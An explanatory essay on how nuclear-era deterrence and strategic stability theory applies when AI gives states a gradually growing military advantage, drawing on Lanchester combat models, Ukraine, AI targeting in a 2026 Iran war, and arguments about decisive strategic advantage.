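# Deterrence and strategic stability when military advantage from AI grows gradually

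## What is strategic stability, and why does nuclear deterrence work like a threshold?

Strategic stability is a condition in which rival states see no gain in starting a war, even in a crisis, and little need for an arms race. American strategists developed the idea in the 1950s and 1960s to describe the US-Soviet nuclear relationship, and most of its vocabulary dates from then. Governments and researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence, which many of them expect to add to military power through gradual improvements in intelligence, targeting, logistics, cyber operations and autonomous weapons. How well this vocabulary fits AI depends on why it worked for nuclear weapons. Much of the reason is that additional capacity for nuclear retaliation hardly matters past a certain point.

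Deterrence is the effort to keep an adversary from attacking by making it expect to end up worse off if it does. Deterrence by denial lowers the attacker's chance of getting what it wants, for example through air defences, fortifications or troops near a border. Deterrence by punishment threatens to harm the attacker whatever happens on the battlefield, and nuclear retaliation against cities is the extreme case. Denial builds up gradually, since each brigade added to the border lowers the attacker's odds a little further. American strategists took most of a decade to work out why nuclear punishment does not build up in this way.

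### Striking first and striking second

A first strike is the attack that opens a nuclear war, and a second strike is the retaliation by the state that was attacked. Many Western commentators of the 1950s paid little attention to the difference. They assumed that once both superpowers had hydrogen bombs, each would deter the other more or less automatically. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, called the balance precarious. The essay came from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that did contract work for the US Air Force, and it criticized the habit of comparing the two arsenals weapon for weapon.

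The journalist Richard Rovere, for example, had written that even if the Soviet Union had ten thousand warheads, with a missile for each, and the United States had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, aggression would still be folly. Wohlstetter replied that Rovere was counting bombs on the ground as though they had already reached their targets. Even if the ten bombers were spread across ten bases, in shelters that could withstand anything short of being inside the bomb crater, the chance that any of them would survive a massive missile attack would be about one in a million. Deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb an attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. A big arsenal does not guarantee it, because one outmoded atomic bomb could destroy a great many supersonic jets and missiles. Strategists use the term counterforce for attacks aimed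 at an opponent's weapons before they can be used.

Wohlstetter listed six hurdles between a peacetime arsenal and a successful retaliation. The force has to operate safely and affordably for years, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory with enough fuel, get through the air defences, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. Losses compound from one hurdle to the next. Suppose, for illustration, that a warhead has an 80% chance of clearing each of the middle four, from surviving the attack to getting through the air defences. About 41% of warheads would arrive, so a state that wants 200 on target would need about 490. If each chance were 70%, only 24% would arrive, and the state would need about 830.

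Some military writers took comfort in this uncertainty, supposing that it would deter an attacker. Wohlstetter thought they were confusing the defender's uncertainty with the attacker's. The defender may not know how many missiles the enemy has or how accurate they are, but the enemy has a much better idea and can choose when to attack. His argument is right about accuracy and timing, but it is less convincing about a leader who must risk whole cities on an operation that nobody has ever carried out.

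American officials later bought forces that could survive an attack. In an American Heritage interview, *Why the Military Can't Get the Figures Right*, Alain Enthoven, an economist who moved from RAND to the Pentagon in 1961, explained that bombers crowded onto a few air bases were more likely to invite an attack than to deter one. He and his colleagues therefore came to prefer Minuteman missiles in dispersed concrete silos and Polaris missiles on submarines. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, a paper on the 1968 budget, compared the ten-year cost of a thousand pounds of payload on each missile. Owning that payload cost $4.5 million on a Minuteman and $14.2 million on a Polaris. For a thousand pounds that was reliable and would survive a heavy Soviet attack, the cost rose to $62 million on Minuteman and $31.8 million on Polaris.

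### Why the damage curve flattens

The Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, a memorandum of December 1964, set the goal of "assured destruction", meaning the capability to destroy the Soviet Union and Communist China as viable societies even after a well-planned surprise attack. In it, McNamara conceded that nobody could say precisely how much destruction this took, and suggested a quarter of the Soviet population and more than two-thirds of industry. Officials later worked with 20 to 25% of the population and half of industry. The State Department's *Editorial Note*, which summarises *How Much Is Enough?* (1971) by Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, describes this standard as a judgement made by the secretary of defense and accepted by the president, Congress and apparently the public.

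Enthoven and Smith also reported Pentagon analysts' estimates of the damage from retaliation. If 100 one-megaton warheads reached the Soviet Union, they would kill about 37 million people, or 15% of the population, and destroy 59% of industrial capacity. Two hundred would kill 21% of the population and destroy 72% of industrial capacity. More warheads would do more damage, the State Department notes, but with sharply diminishing returns for the money.

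The curve is already flattening in those two rows. The first hundred warheads destroy 59% of industry, and the second hundred destroy only another 13%. If the added destruction kept shrinking at that rate with each further hundred, the total would level off at about 76%. Deaths level off more slowly, with the first hundred warheads killing 15% of the population and the second hundred another 6%, presumably because people are more spread out than factories. Enthoven called this the "flat-of-the-curve" argument. He told American Heritage that more missiles do not cause more destruction because "you've shot at everything that's worth shooting at."

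A number that varies smoothly can still produce a threshold. If a state could retaliate with 1,000 warheads, a rival that learned to destroy half of them before launch would have made a major engineering achievement, but the remaining 500 would still wreck the rival's society. The rival could keep improving for years and remain this vulnerable. The damage to its industry would begin to drop steeply only once it faced 200 warheads or fewer, and it could hope to win with bearable losses only if that number were near zero. This kind of advantage is threshold-like, meaning that it does little until it passes some level and then changes the outcome abruptly.

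The threshold is partly a matter of opinion, because the damage curve bends gradually, with no sharp break, and someone had to decide which point on it was unacceptable. Rovere thought ten bombs were clearly enough. Wohlstetter thought a modest civil defence might keep the damage from ten delivered bombs tolerable. McNamara's standard called for about 200. These estimates differ by a factor of twenty, but the disagreement mattered little in practice once both superpowers had forces well above all of them.

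Deterrence depends on the force that would survive an attack, so limits on arms can make both sides less safe. In *The strategy of conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) considered an agreement to cap the number of missiles on both sides. Suppose each side needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each missile fired has an even chance of destroying its target. If each side has 200, an attacker can fire all of its missiles and reduce the victim to 100, the minimum needed for deterrence. If each has 400, the attacker needs two missiles per target, or 800 in all, to do the same, but has only 400. If each has 800, it needs 2,400. A high ceiling can thus be safer than a low one, which Schelling called a "downright reversal" of what more traditional thinking about disarmament would suggest.

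### Crises and arms races

Strategists usually divide strategic stability into crisis stability and arms-race stability. A relationship has crisis stability if neither side gains much by attacking first, even when both fear that war is close. It has arms-race stability if neither side gains much by adding to its arsenal or has much to fear when the other does. A RAND study of nuclear crisis stability instead describes stability as the likelihood that nobody will launch a large first strike over some long period, such as the next hundred years. That makes stability a matter of degree, which is probably the better way to think of it.

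The danger in a crisis is that each side's fear of being attacked can increase the other's. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether this cycle could trap two rational players. Each may have only a slight motive to attack, but each knows that the other might attack out of fear. This gives each a further reason to go first, and each knows that the other can reason the same way.

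Such fear is enough to start a war when a state expects to lose less by striking first than by waiting. Let F be the state's loss if it strikes first, S its loss if the enemy strikes first, and p the probability it assigns to an enemy attack. If the state loses nothing under continued peace, its expected loss from waiting is p × S, so striking first is better only when p is greater than F/S. When F is nearly as large as S, the state would have to be almost certain of an attack for striking first to make sense.

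The Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965) projected how many Americans would die in a nuclear war in 1975 under several programmes, depending on who struck first.

| American programme | Deaths if the Soviet Union strikes first (millions) | Deaths if the United States strikes first (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliatory forces and existing civil defence | 130–135 | 95–105 |
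| The same, plus $28.1 billion of measures to limit damage, including missile defence for 20 cities | 80–95 | 25–40 |
| A similar defence after a large Soviet build-up | 105–110 | 35–55 |

Using the midpoints and counting only American deaths, F/S is about 0.75 in the top row, so a president following the rule would strike only after judging the chance of a Soviet attack to be above three in four. The extra defences save tens of millions of Americans whoever starts the war, but they also lower F/S to about 0.37. They help most against the weakened retaliation of a country that has already lost many of its missiles, which makes striking first more attractive. No real president would decide by such a ratio, but this effect is why people worried about missile defence.

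McNamara thought a surprise attack in normal times was especially unlikely. If nuclear war came, he expected it to grow out of a crisis or a limited war. One route he named was a Soviet attack prompted by fear that the United States was about to strike. Survivable forces are the obvious remedy. Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, recommended them as protection against accidents, false alarms and deliberate mischief, because a government whose weapons can survive an attack has time to find out whether one is really under way.

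The last row of the table shows that, by building more missiles, the Soviet Union could undo almost half of what American defences had achieved against a Soviet first strike. The Department of Defense thought this would cost the Soviet Union substantially less than the defences cost the United States. McNamara rejected a major programme of such defences as very expensive and probably infeasible. A country gains little from an arms race if its rival can cheaply restore the threat to retaliate.

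As a prediction, this was rather poor. The Department of Defense counted 224 operational Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles in mid-1965 and expected 500 to 800 by mid-1970, while McNamara himself was recommending multiple warheads for American missiles. McNamara noted that the Soviets seemed to see American forces as a potential first-strike threat, just as Americans saw theirs. The flat part of the curve implied that each government could safely stop building, but it didn't show how much extra protection a nervous government would want against a rival's next invention.

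A state launches a preemptive attack because it believes the other side is about to strike. Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967 is the usual example, though historians dispute how close Egypt was to attacking. A state starts a preventive war because it expects the military balance to worsen later, even if its rival has no present intention of fighting. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 followed this logic on a small scale, since Iraq had no bomb and Israel wanted to stop it from getting one. Forces that can survive a first strike reduce the fear behind preemption because they remove the advantage of striking first. They also weaken the motive for preventive war, but only as long as the declining state expects its own forces to remain survivable.

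### War as a failure of bargaining

Deterrence theorists study what keeps states from fighting, and the political scientist James Fearon asked in "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995) why states fight at all when a settlement would spare the lives and wealth that war destroys.

Suppose two states dispute a prize, such as a province, and the first has a 60% chance of winning a war for it. War would do each side damage worth 10% of the prize. On average, the first state can expect 50% of the prize's value from a war (60 less 10), so it prefers any settlement that gives it more than that. The second can expect 30% (40 less 10), so it prefers any settlement that gives the first state less than 70%. Both states are therefore better off with any division that gives the first between 50% and 70% than with fighting. This bargaining range is 20 points wide, which is the damage to the two sides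 added together.

In this simple model, there is always a range of settlements that both sides prefer to war, and Fearon asks why states sometimes fail to reach one. One of his answers is that states know their own strength better than their rivals do, and have reasons to exaggerate or hide it. Another is that a rising state cannot bind itself not to exploit its later strength. This commitment problem explains many preventive wars.

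In the same model, suppose nuclear weapons make war more damaging to each side than the whole prize is worth. The bargaining range then covers every possible division from 0 to 100%. If the first state's chance of victory rises from 60% to 65%, this range stays the same, because both sides still prefer any division to war. In the original case, the same rise moves the range to between 55% and 75%. If the first state currently holds 52%, it was content before the rise but now has a reason to demand more or to fight. Another five-point gain would shift the range again.

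Classical stability theory is thus reassuring largely because of the flat part of the curve, where a rival can improve its forces without changing what either side should do. An advantage is continuous if each small gain in capability brings a small gain in power, as in the example with conventional costs. What happens to the theory if military advantage accumulates in small steps like these?

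## In what sense is military advantage from AI continuous?

A better AI model changes the military balance only after a long series of steps. AI capability grows over time as developers train new models. Armed forces turn some of that capability into military power by buying systems, training people and changing how they fight. Military power then affects who wins a war and what each side loses. Change can be gradual in one of these three relationships and abrupt in another.

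Nuclear weapons provide examples of both. In July 1945 the United States went from having no atomic bomb to having one, a clear step in capability. The resulting military power grew gradually, and in 1948 the country still had only about fifty bombs. Missile accuracy later improved smoothly for decades, but this hardly changed the likely outcome of a nuclear war because it happened on the flat part of the damage curve.

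### Many small steps make a slope

It is uncertain how smoothly AI capability itself will grow. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, describes two extreme cases, one in which capability improves gradually as developers spend more on computing and one in which it improves abruptly. So far, improvement has been mostly gradual, with some jumps. Developers built the largest models of early 2026 with more than ten billion times the computing power of the largest models of 2010, and performance rose steadily over that period. In autumn 2024, though, a method that gave models more time to reason before answering brought an immediate jump in performance on many hard problems. Progress would also speed up if AI systems took over most AI research.

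Even smooth growth in capability can have abrupt military effects. Pruet and colleagues give the example of planning depth, which is how many decisions ahead a system can reliably judge the consequences. Suppose a commander leaves a supply route open as a trap, and an enemy that takes it gets into trouble only eight decisions later. An enemy planner that looks five decisions ahead will take the route, and improving it to look seven ahead won't change that, but improving it to look eight ahead will.

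A real campaign contains many traps, some of which can only be seen by looking more decisions ahead than others, so a planner that looks one decision further will usually avoid a few more of them. Similarly, a translation tool or a target-recognition model may be useless until its error rate falls below some level, but if a military has hundreds of such tools, they will become useful at different times. Many small improvements at different points add up to a nearly continuous one, which is probably the best reason to expect a continuous advantage from AI.

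The argument fails if one use of AI matters far more than all the others, or if many uses mature together. There is some reason to expect many to mature together, since models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding and writing at the same time. Pruet and colleagues point out that if that continues, the group that first reaches one important level of capability will be the first to reach many.

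### What a 20% edge does in battle

Suppose AI makes each unit of one army 20% more effective than each unit of an equally large enemy army. In 1914, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published two simple models of combat that differ on how much this advantage matters.

Let A and B be the number of units on each side, and let a and b be the rates at which one unit of each side destroys enemy units. If every unit can see and aim at any enemy unit, each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it:

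dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

Throughout such a battle, aA² − bB² stays constant, which is why the model is called the "square law". If both sides start with N units and a is 1.2 times b, the better side still has N × √(1 − 1/1.2) units, or about 41% of its force, when the other side has none.

Now suppose that units fire into an area without seeing their targets. A larger force then offers more targets, so losses depend on both numbers:

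dA/dt = −bAB and dB/dt = −aAB

This time aA − bB stays constant, which gives the "linear law". The better side ends with N × (1 − 1/1.2) units, about 17% of its force. A series of one-on-one duels gives the same result. The better side keeps much more of its force under the square law because each enemy unit it destroys leaves fewer to shoot back, so its early lead compounds.

| Edge in effectiveness | Winner's surviving force, square law | Winner's surviving force, linear law |
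|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1% |
| 5% | 22% | 5% |
| 10% | 30% | 9% |
| 20% | 41% | 17% |
| 50% | 58% | 33% |
| 100% | 71% | 50% |

In both models the side with the slightest edge always wins, so the outcome switches from defeat to victory as a side passes equality. Under the square law, the share of the winner's force that survives also rises fastest near equality. A 1% advantage saves a tenth of the winner's original force, while going from a 50% to a 100% advantage saves only another 13% of that force.

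Luck smooths out the step in real battles. A general with a 1% edge would be only slightly more likely to win, much like the state in the bargaining example whose chance of victory rises from 60% to 65%. The enemy can also cancel a 20% edge in effectiveness by fielding about 10% more units under the square law, or 20% more under the linear law. A rival could therefore offset an AI lead of this size by buying more ordinary weapons.

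These models leave out most of what decides wars. Lanchester assumed that both sides fight until one has nothing left, but armies usually retreat or surrender long before that. His equations also omit terrain, supplies, reinforcements and surprise, and each side's effectiveness stays fixed however the other side adapts. Analysts have fitted the equations to historical battles with mixed results. Perhaps the biggest problem in applying them to AI is that the user has to supply each side's effectiveness, so we can't use them to work out whether software that finds an enemy headquarters adds 2% or 200% to it.

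### How armies absorbed electricity

History gives some idea of how fast new technology turns into military power. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, compared AI with electricity. They regard both as general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, find uses across the whole economy and bring their full benefits only when other technologies change around them. A factory that swapped its steam engine for an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came when factory owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building. Industrial dynamos appeared in the 1870s, but their full effect on manufacturing productivity did not come until the 1920s.

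Armed forces were no quicker to adopt electricity. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888 and British warships carried wireless telegraphs by 1900, but the German air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The US Navy took about fifteen years to work radio into its operations, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. Radar, one of the most important military uses of electricity, did not play a major part in war until the 1940s.

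Ding and Dafoe also argue that a lead in such a technology depends on the whole industry behind it. Russia was the first country to use electronic countermeasures in combat, in 1904, but it had few skilled electrical workers and imported critical components. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, German commanders could listen to detailed Russian marching orders, and their forces captured about 100,000 men. Russian submarines, which required a much narrower set of skills, came closer to matching British ones. If AI is like electricity, a country will not catch up by building a single clever weapon, but its rival's lead will also grow slowly.

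Ding and Dafoe suggested that AI's main military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s, counting from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, though they allowed that countries may now be adopting new technologies faster than they used to. One case study of electricity cannot establish a timetable for AI, and the two technologies spread differently. A developer can send an improved model to thousands of users overnight, whereas a navy had to rewire its ships.

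Other researchers have reached similar conclusions about adoption without the electrical comparison. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) describes AI as improving other capabilities and doubts that developing an advanced system would lead straight to effective military use. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) separates the race to develop advanced AI from the race to adopt it for military purposes. Jackson thinks even the winner of the development race would receive the benefits over time, and that accidents would offset some of them. Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the navy, told Pruet and colleagues that a feast is no use if "your jaw is wired shut," meaning that advanced AI is no use to a military that cannot adopt it.

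### Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the longest recent test of new technology between large armies. Eighteen months into it, the political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in Military Times (2023) that the results were mostly familiar, even though the tools were sometimes new. Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half of the tanks they started with, but such heavy losses do not necessarily mean the tank is obsolete. Germany's losses, including replacements, were 113% of its starting tanks in 1943 and 122% in 1944.

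Biddle made a similar comparison for artillery. With drones to find targets and some guided shells, Ukrainian guns had caused about eight Russian casualties per hundred rounds, compared with about three in the Second World War and two in the First. The figure of eight assumes that artillery caused 85% of Russian casualties, and it relies on the Ukrainian defence ministry's estimate of the total, which may well be too high. If the figure is right, artillery became deadlier by an average of a little over 1% a year for eight decades. A gain that small would not have alarmed a rival in any single year, but the gains accumulated, and an army with 1940s gunnery would be badly outmatched today.

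Biddle's explanation is that armies adapt. Russian forces learned to jam the satellite signals that guide American-made HIMARS rockets, and soldiers on both sides spread out, dug in and hid. An army that hides its units forces the enemy to fire at areas instead of visible targets, which moves the battle from Lanchester's square law towards his linear law. Under the linear law, the same 20% edge leaves the winner with 17% of its force, compared with 41% under the square law.

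How commanders use their forces can matter more than such an edge. An analysis in War on the Rocks points out that tanks were prominent in both the breakthroughs and the stalemates of the war's early phase. Attackers advanced quickly where defences were shallow or short of troops, and slowly, with heavy fire support, where defences were deep and well prepared. Some Russian columns that raced ahead outran their supplies and suffered heavy losses.

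Drones have become far more important since Biddle wrote. Zagorodnyuk (2026), a former Ukrainian defence minister, reports in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* that drone units make up 20% of Ukraine's force but cause more than 80% of enemy casualties, or about sixteen times as many per person as the rest of the force. This ratio exaggerates what drones do alone, since infantry holding a trench force the enemy into the open, where drones can hit them. Even so, the change in drones' importance is far bigger than the change Biddle found in artillery.

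The firepower added by drones has not produced a matching change in the war's outcome. Both sides have drones, so much of the added firepower cancels out. Zagorodnyuk describes the current phase of the war as one of intense technological competition, with less emphasis on territorial gains. According to a Hoover Institution essay, drones have made exposed soldiers and vehicles easier to hit but are less useful for taking and holding ground. Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, doubts that aerial drones will stay decisive as countermeasures improve.

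Zagorodnyuk's main claim is that these changes amount to a revolution, in which an army that keeps its old methods becomes hopelessly uncompetitive. Advantage could still grow gradually between two armies that both keep adapting, but a peacetime army that ignored the changes could face a sudden disadvantage on the first day of its next war.

The drone figures also reflect AI only in part, because human pilots fly many of these aircraft by video link. Zagorodnyuk describes the role of autonomy as growing but uneven. Kasapoglu, also of the Hudson Institute, says AI contributes mainly through the networks that connect drones, sensors, software and commanders.

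### Iran and the uses behind the front

The effect of AI itself is easier to measure in American targeting. The Maven Smart System, built largely by the software company Palantir, puts satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on a single map. AI models mark possible targets, and the software suggests which aircraft or missiles could strike them. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American army corps's targeting cell of about 20 people matched one from the 2003 Iraq war with more than 2,000.

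On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before the system existed. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American campaign, said AI tools could do in seconds work that had taken hours or even days, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. He added that humans would always make the final decision to shoot.

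The gain appears to be smaller on the battlefield than in the targeting cell. In the exercise, each member of the cell did the work of about a hundred people, but first-day strikes rose at most tenfold. *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026), by the civilian harm monitor Airwars, suggests a smaller rise. It compares published military figures and finds that the United States and Israel hit roughly twice as many targets in the first days in Iran as Israel hit in the opening days of its 2023 bombardment of Gaza. Israel had AI targeting tools in Gaza too, so the comparison could understate AI's effect, but it could also overstate it because the Iran campaign had two air forces instead of one.

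After three weeks the American campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS figures in Al-Monitor (2026). By then something other than the speed of finding targets was presumably limiting the pace, such as the supply of munitions or of targets worth hitting. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance, so outsiders cannot easily separate the software's contribution from that of the aircraft and missiles.

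Faster targeting can also spread mistakes faster. On the first day of the war, bombs hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, mostly students. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a New York Times report that an ongoing American investigation had found the United States responsible. According to *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, the cause seems to have been faulty historical data. RUSI treats this as a human error in a process where AI tools almost certainly played some part.

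Maven's history is some evidence against the prediction that AI's main effects will not come until the 2050s. The Pentagon began the project in 2017 and was relying on it in a major war nine years later. Palantir says the number of Maven users doubled every six months for more than two years, from which CSIS infers about 80,000 users by 2026. But Maven may be an early success of the kind electricity also had. French forces used electric searchlights during the siege of Paris in 1870, decades before radio changed naval warfare. The Pentagon's larger plan to link sensors and weapons across all its forces is much less advanced, and in April 2025 government auditors found that the Pentagon still had no framework for guiding that work.

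Most military AI is used further from the fighting. RUSI reports that the US Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the armed forces, counts more than 200 uses and 55 AI models at various stages of deployment. Some of these tools help predict when equipment will need repair or help speed up deliveries of fuel and ammunition. Armed forces also use AI to generate training scenarios and sift through intercepted messages in several languages. There are almost no public measurements of how much these uses add to combat power, so it is only a plausible inference that each adds a little and that together they add a lot.

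There is at least a rough estimate of the room for improvement in intelligence analysis. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, recalled that staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If software halved the time spent gathering data, the same staff would have about seventeen times as many hours for analysis. Intelligence would not improve in the same proportion, because analysts would still lack any information that sensors had not recorded.

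There is even less public evidence on cyber operations in war. According to ThreatBeat, a security news site, a RAND paper argues that past cyberattacks have mostly had tactical effects because attackers could not predict the results with confidence or assemble enough experts for large operations. AI agents, which can pursue a goal with some independence, could ease the shortage of experts and so let a state run many more operations at once, but they would do less to make the results predictable.

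### Could one application be a wonder weapon?

Cyber operations are also the usual example of how AI could bring a sudden advantage. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre's (2025) testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, draws on a RAND paper written with Joel Predd. The first of the five problems is a "wonder weapon", a capability that appears suddenly and proves decisive. Mitre's example is a system that finds and exploits weaknesses in enemy networks so well that it could completely disable the enemy's ability to retaliate in cyberspace. Mitre asked the senators to imagine a company announcing a model that could do the work of a million programmers as capable as the top 1% of human ones.

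Such a system could avoid much of the slow absorption that held back radio, because it would need no new factories or army-wide retraining, and a small team could use it soon after it worked. A technology with hundreds of modest uses can also have one or two that outweigh most of the others. Electricity is a precedent. Ding and Dafoe cite an assessment that radio intelligence was the most important single factor in defeating German submarines in the First World War.

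An attacker may struggle to trust that a disabling cyberattack would work. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not make a disarming strike against nuclear forces reliable, because the task is extremely complex, nobody can test it in real conditions, and the defender can use decoys or disconnect its systems. These objections apply with less force to a cyberattack, because the attacker can rehearse against copies of commercial software and is unlikely to lose whole cities if the attack fails.

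A defender with a similar model could also find and repair many of the same weaknesses. How long the advantage lasts would depend on how far behind the defender is and how quickly it can patch its networks. Patching old military equipment may take months. The attacker would still need ships, aircraft or troops in position to turn the disruption into a lasting gain. Mitre lists a broader "systemic shift" in military power as a separate problem. On that problem, Mitre says that being able to adopt a new technology has historically mattered more than being first to invent it, which is closer to Ding and Dafoe's view.

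## Could a gradual lead still become a decisive one?

A lead could become overwhelming even without a weapon that gives a sudden advantage, if AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. A head start of a few months would then matter more over time, even if each new model were only slightly better than the one before.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the end point of this process, a decisive strategic advantage, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016) quotes his definition of the term as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". Among states, that means a lead so large that no rival or coalition could resist the leader. The term describes what the leader could do, so a cautious government might have such an advantage and never use it.

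### How six months can become a factor of eight

Suppose two states improve their AI along the same exponential path, and one is six months behind the other. The gap between them is then however much the leader has improved in the past six months:

leader's capability ÷ follower's capability = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

A leader who is six months ahead is about 1.4 times (2^0.5) as capable as the follower if capability doubles every twelve months, and 8 times (2^3) as capable if it doubles every two months.

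| Doubling time | Leader's advantage with a six-month lead | Leader's advantage with a two-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 1.1 times |
| 6 months | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| 3 months | 4 times | 1.6 times |
| 2 months | 8 times | 2 times |
| 1 month | 64 times | 4 times |

The gap can open quickly. A state's doubling time could drop from twelve months to two once its AI can do most of the research. If the leader reached that point six months before the follower, it would be 2.5 times ahead after two months, 4.5 times after four, and 8 times after six. The follower would then speed up as well, and the ratio would stop growing.

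The gap can also close. If the fast period lasts only six months before progress returns to its old pace, the ratio falls back to 1.4 over the following six months. The ratio would stay above four for just under five months, so the leader might have to use its advantage soon or lose it.

Eight times the capability may not produce eight times the military power, but suppose, as the best case for the leader, that it made each of its units eight times as effective. To cancel this advantage, the follower would need 2.8 times as many units under Lanchester's square law, or eight times as many under his linear law. If the leader's units were only 1.4 times as effective, the follower would need 19% more units under the square law, or 41% more under the linear law. Many states could field 19% more units, but few could triple their armed forces in six months.

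### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) responds to people who expected AI to resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. They thought this growth would be spread among many competitors, and that nobody could dominate without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined.

Kokotajlo replied that a thirty-year technological lead has often been enough for domination since the Industrial Revolution began. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of defeating the entire world of 1910. If progress becomes 10 times faster, a three-year lead should be enough, and if it becomes 100 times faster, a lead of about four months should be. Leads of that length are common in the technology industry. The leader would not need to out-invent everyone else, because it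 could use all public discoveries as well as its own secret ones. Kokotajlo put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive advantage in such a world at 30% or more.

This argument is weakest where it relies on history. Kokotajlo admitted that he was no historian, and most of his examples involve ships and aircraft, where a new model can make an old one useless. A thirty-year lead in technology helps less with holding conquered territory, which takes soldiers and supplies.

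Kokotajlo himself later found a different mistake, writing in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart move further apart as they accelerate, but the second stays three seconds behind. Similarly, if each project relies only on its own discoveries, the leader gets further ahead in ideas while its lead in time stays the same, as in the example of the two states.

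If most discoveries are public, a project's lead in time shrinks as research speeds up. Suppose a project has 10 secret ideas and its rivals gain 10 ideas a year, so they need a year to catch up. Research then speeds up until the rivals gain 100 ideas a year, mostly from public sources. Even if the project now has 20 secret ideas, the rivals need only about ten weeks to match it. In the table, a state whose lead shrinks from six months to two while the doubling time falls to two months ends up at twice its rival's level, instead of the eight times it would have reached with a six-month lead.

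A lead in time can grow if the leader improves faster, perhaps because it has more computing power. If two states start level, and one doubles its capability every two months and the other every three, the first will be four times as capable after a year and sixteen times as capable after two. Its lead in time will be six months after the first year and a year after the second.

Kokotajlo concluded that the original argument was wrong, but still thought a decisive advantage was possible if, for example, a single company did 30% of the strategically relevant research. Paul Christiano, the AI researcher whose comparison with the Industrial Revolution had prompted the argument, agreed that a major power could pull ahead and eventually win a war "handily". He doubted that a company could do the same, which seems reasonable because a state already has an army that can use the technology.

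### Can the follower catch up?

Followers have often stolen technology they could not develop themselves. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo thinks a single AI company would leak less than a whole economy. But a trained AI model is a file, and anyone who copies its weights (the numbers that store what the model has learned) has the finished product.

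Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo. In the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they expect that if American companies soon train an AI that can replace their best researchers, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their secrets. If a follower stole a complete copy every two months while capability doubled every two months, it would never be more than a factor of two behind, provided it had enough chips to run what it stole.

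*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that only an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap could give one state a decisive advantage, because gradual improvement would let other states build their own systems and keep roughly level. But the two states above end up with an eightfold gap without any discontinuity. Whether a lead becomes decisive depends on how much the leader improves in the time its rival takes to respond. The paper adds that rivals who saw a leap coming could intervene before it was complete, which is also the idea behind mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a proposed form of deterrence by sabotage.

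*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports another reply from sceptics, that procurement, production and adoption would slow the leader down. How much this helps the follower depends on the kind of delay. If both armies take three years to field whatever their laboratories produce, an eightfold gap between the laboratories will appear between the armies three years later. This delay doesn't shrink the gap, but it gives the follower three years to copy the leader. If factories and training schools instead limit how much an army can improve each year, the gap does shrink. For example, if each army can double its effectiveness only once a year, the leader will stay 1.4 times as effective as a follower six months behind, however fast the software improves.

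### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only nuclear power from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, but it did not use those four years to dominate the world. During that time, communist governments took control of Eastern Europe, and in June 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin.

One reason is that the small arsenal of those years gave the United States less military power than it might seem. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40% but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe. By the time the United States had several hundred bombs, it no longer had a nuclear monopoly.

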